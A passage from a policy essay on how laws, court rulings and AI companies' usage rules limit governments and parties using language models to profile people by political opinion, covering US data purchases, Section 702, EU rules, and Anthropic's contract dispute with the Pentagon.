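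| Keeping welfare records from parties | Collecting and carrying out | Governing parties | The party may control the welfare office |

### What American agencies can buy

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of someone's location history. In June 2026 it extended the requirement to shorter periods. Federal agencies argue that these rulings cover only data they force a company to produce, so they buy similar data from brokers without a warrant.

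Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. It also cites reports that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. A language model would let analysts search such data by opinion as well as by name.

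The Pentagon says that law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, but it doesn't count these data purchases as surveillance. A 2024 government policy calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data but largely lets each agency decide what counts as sensitive.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, introduced in March 2026 with bipartisan support, would also ban such purchases, according to a summary from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office. Congress hasn't passed that bill either. A ban would make it harder for federal agencies to collect data, but it wouldn't cover posts that anyone can read, and a political party could still buy from data brokers.

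### Searching messages the government already has

The same bill would require a warrant before officials look at Americans' messages collected under Section 702, a law that lets the National Security Agency target foreigners abroad. The agency had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025 and also collected the messages of Americans in contact with them. The FBI has broken the rules for searching this collection, for example by looking up political donors and people arrested at protests.

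Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models would weaken the remaining rules. Agencies are supposed to delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could write thousands of those justifications, so the official would only have to sign them. Reports replace Americans' names with labels, but a model might identify them from context. Search rules apply when an analyst types in an American's name or email address, but an analyst who asks a model about a protest may not need to enter either.

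These are predictions, since outsiders don't know how the agencies use language models on this data. The essay comes from the Brennan Center, which campaigns for the reform bill. But the point about written justifications seems right, and it applies to any rule that relies on tedious paperwork to deter officials.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the surveillance has continued under approvals a secret court had already given. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported in November that supporters hoped to renew the law through the annual defence bill before the new Congress began. Jim Himes, a leading Democratic supporter, expected the next Congress to insist on a very different version.

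The US Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer to banning loyalty files outright. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people use their rights to free speech and assembly, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. Congress passed it a few years after learning that the Army had spied on civil rights and anti-war groups. The Army had used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

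### Europe's rules on scores, texts and advertisements

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer individuals' political opinions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. This ban doesn't cover inferring opinions from what people write.

The Act also bans social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. An education ministry might well break this rule if it scored the teacher on five years of posts and denied her a promotion because of the score. The case would be less clear if an official only asked a model to summarise her views.

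Profiling from text therefore falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It treats political opinions as sensitive data, which organisations may use only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive even if it reveals sensitive information only indirectly, so this restriction probably covers a model's guess about the teacher's politics. But one exception applies to information that people have plainly made public themselves, which might include her complaints about power cuts. Another allows parties to keep data on their members and regular contacts.

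Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but in practice the fines can be small. In Hungary, Mediaworks' fine for linking to the map of Tisza's app users came to about 80 cents per person on the map.

Since October 2025, EU rules have forbidden profiling people by their political opinions to target online political advertisements. Advertisers also need separate, explicit consent to use other personal data. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. The rules and the companies' withdrawal make it harder for a party to reach selected voters online, but the party can still send someone to their homes.

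National security is the largest gap. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to each country. A security service searching for political opponents may therefore be exempt from rules that apply to a school, a welfare office or a party.

Such services still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary's secret surveillance law, partly because a minister rather than a judge approved the surveillance. Hungary still hadn't fixed the law in 2021, when an international group of journalists reported that someone had targeted Hungarian reporters with the spyware Pegasus.

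### What AI companies refuse to do

Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to surveil or profile people without their consent, including by building dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents. It also bars the use of Claude from some countries. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

A customer who loses an account has to find another model or come back under a false identity. That probably makes profiling only a little harder, because users in the Chinese and Iranian cases often got help before Anthropic caught them. Company rules may do more to raise the political risk. An official who uses a foreign company's model gives that company evidence of what he is doing, and the company may publish it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

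Companies can also agree to different terms with governments. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but not mass surveillance of foreigners.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used its model. If officials had secretly broken the limits, the company would probably have found out only from a leak.

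### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier from military contracts.

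Anthropic mainly argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI, so "all lawful uses" could include turning purchased data into a profile of almost anyone. The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that no supplier should have a veto over its work. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government's position. It argues that a company can turn down the government's business, but can't become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. It also argues that officials who answer to voters should make those decisions.

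That argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and another company might refuse something most voters want. But it relies on elected officials having written adequate laws, and Congress has argued about data purchases for years without settling the question.

The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any comparable AI model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law.

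The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that a restricted model might fail during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a company openly enforcing its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

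Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't force the Pentagon to accept limits on surveillance. Under Lin's ruling, the government is free to choose another supplier, so if one refuses, it only has to switch. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests switching takes some work. A supplier that refuses may lose far more. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

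### What the other companies agreed to

By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

OpenAI's contract with the Department of War first ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (Axios, 2026) notes that this did not cover public information. After a backlash, OpenAI announced stronger wording. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the new wording prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data, and that the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the models.

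OpenAI also runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, so it should have a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had. But the new wording covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. The government already calls the collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 "incidental", and it could describe other surveillance the same way.

Google says it also objects to mass domestic surveillance. But according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), it agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract documents obtained through a lawsuit by the outlet. Officials had blacked out the whole oversight section of OpenAI's contract, and the documents released for Google and Elon Musk's xAI contained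 no such section. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well any of these promises would hold.

### Models that run without a supplier

A government that no company will serve can download an open-weight model, which the model's maker can't switch off. Closing an account also doesn't stop software that is already running, as in Mali.

Running such a model for this job doesn't take much hardware. Reading the 10 million files means processing 500 billion tokens. A server with eight AI chips could plausibly read 30,000 tokens a second, judging by the figures DeepSeek published for its own servers in 2025. At that speed, it would read the files in a little over six months and write the summaries in another two or three weeks. If the server cost $350,000, that would be about what DeepSeek charges for the same work, and the government could use the server again. Restrictions on chip exports can hold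 back a country that wants to train leading models, but they would hardly stop it from buying one server.

Data and staff are bigger obstacles. Staff have to get the records, connect the databases and keep everything working. The fifty engineers and clerks in the earlier example would cost more each year than the server, and any of them might talk to a journalist.

Company rules may therefore matter most while a government is building its system. If Claude had refused to write the Malian software, the consultant might have had to hire engineers. Such refusals will be less of an obstacle as open-weight models get better at programming.

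### Protecting jobs and benefits

Some rules don't depend on controlling the AI model. If a personnel office can't refuse a teacher a promotion because of her politics, a party boss has much less use for a file on her.

In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that governments generally can't base the hiring, promotion or transfer of ordinary public employees on party loyalty. Violations are hard to prove because rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason. Chicago was under court orders against political hiring for decades, but in 2006 a jury convicted aides to the mayor of rigging city hiring. They had faked interview scores, and investigators found a list of thousands of applicants and their political sponsors. An exam with published marks would make rigging harder, because the boss would have to explain why he passed over the top scorer.

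Current employees also need protection from dismissal. In April 2025 the Trump administration proposed making it easier to fire people from about 50,000 federal posts that influence policy. Cheap monitoring of officials' messages threatens them much more if they can't appeal a dismissal.

Welfare offices can also keep their records away from parties. They can publish the rules on who qualifies, log every search of the database and let families appeal to someone the mayor doesn't control. A party would then have to go back to asking brokers who needs help, or bribe a clerk. India's Election Commission tried a version of this in Andhra Pradesh, but only after the volunteers had been visiting the same households for more than four years. Keeping the records separate would have achieved little in Venezuela, because the people running the benefit card also wanted the votes.

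### Where the law is weakest

One objection is that law restrains rulers least where profiling is most dangerous. No court is likely to stop a Chinese state security bureau from writing dossiers, and Mali's rule on court orders didn't stop the consultant there. In such places, legal limits add almost nothing to the cost of profiling, and refusals by foreign companies add only a little.

Many governments fall somewhere in between, quietly breaking rules but still holding elections they can lose. If they lose, an illegal list becomes evidence. Hungarian police questioned the former state secretary over the Tisza data a few months after that official's government lost power. Officials who expect to face prosecutors one day have a reason to refuse to help, even if their current bosses ignore the law.

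Laws can also limit how much personal data a future government inherits. A new leader can quickly drop promises about how officials will use data. On 5 June 2026, for example, Trump replaced the previous administration's safeguards for national security AI with a memorandum that endorses civil liberties but gives no details on how to protect them. However, a new leader can't read messages that were deleted or never collected, which is a reason to prefer early deletion and bans on collection to rules about use, although police would also lose records that could help them solve ordinary crimes. Deletion by the government isn't enough if data brokers keep their copies, because the next government could buy the data back.
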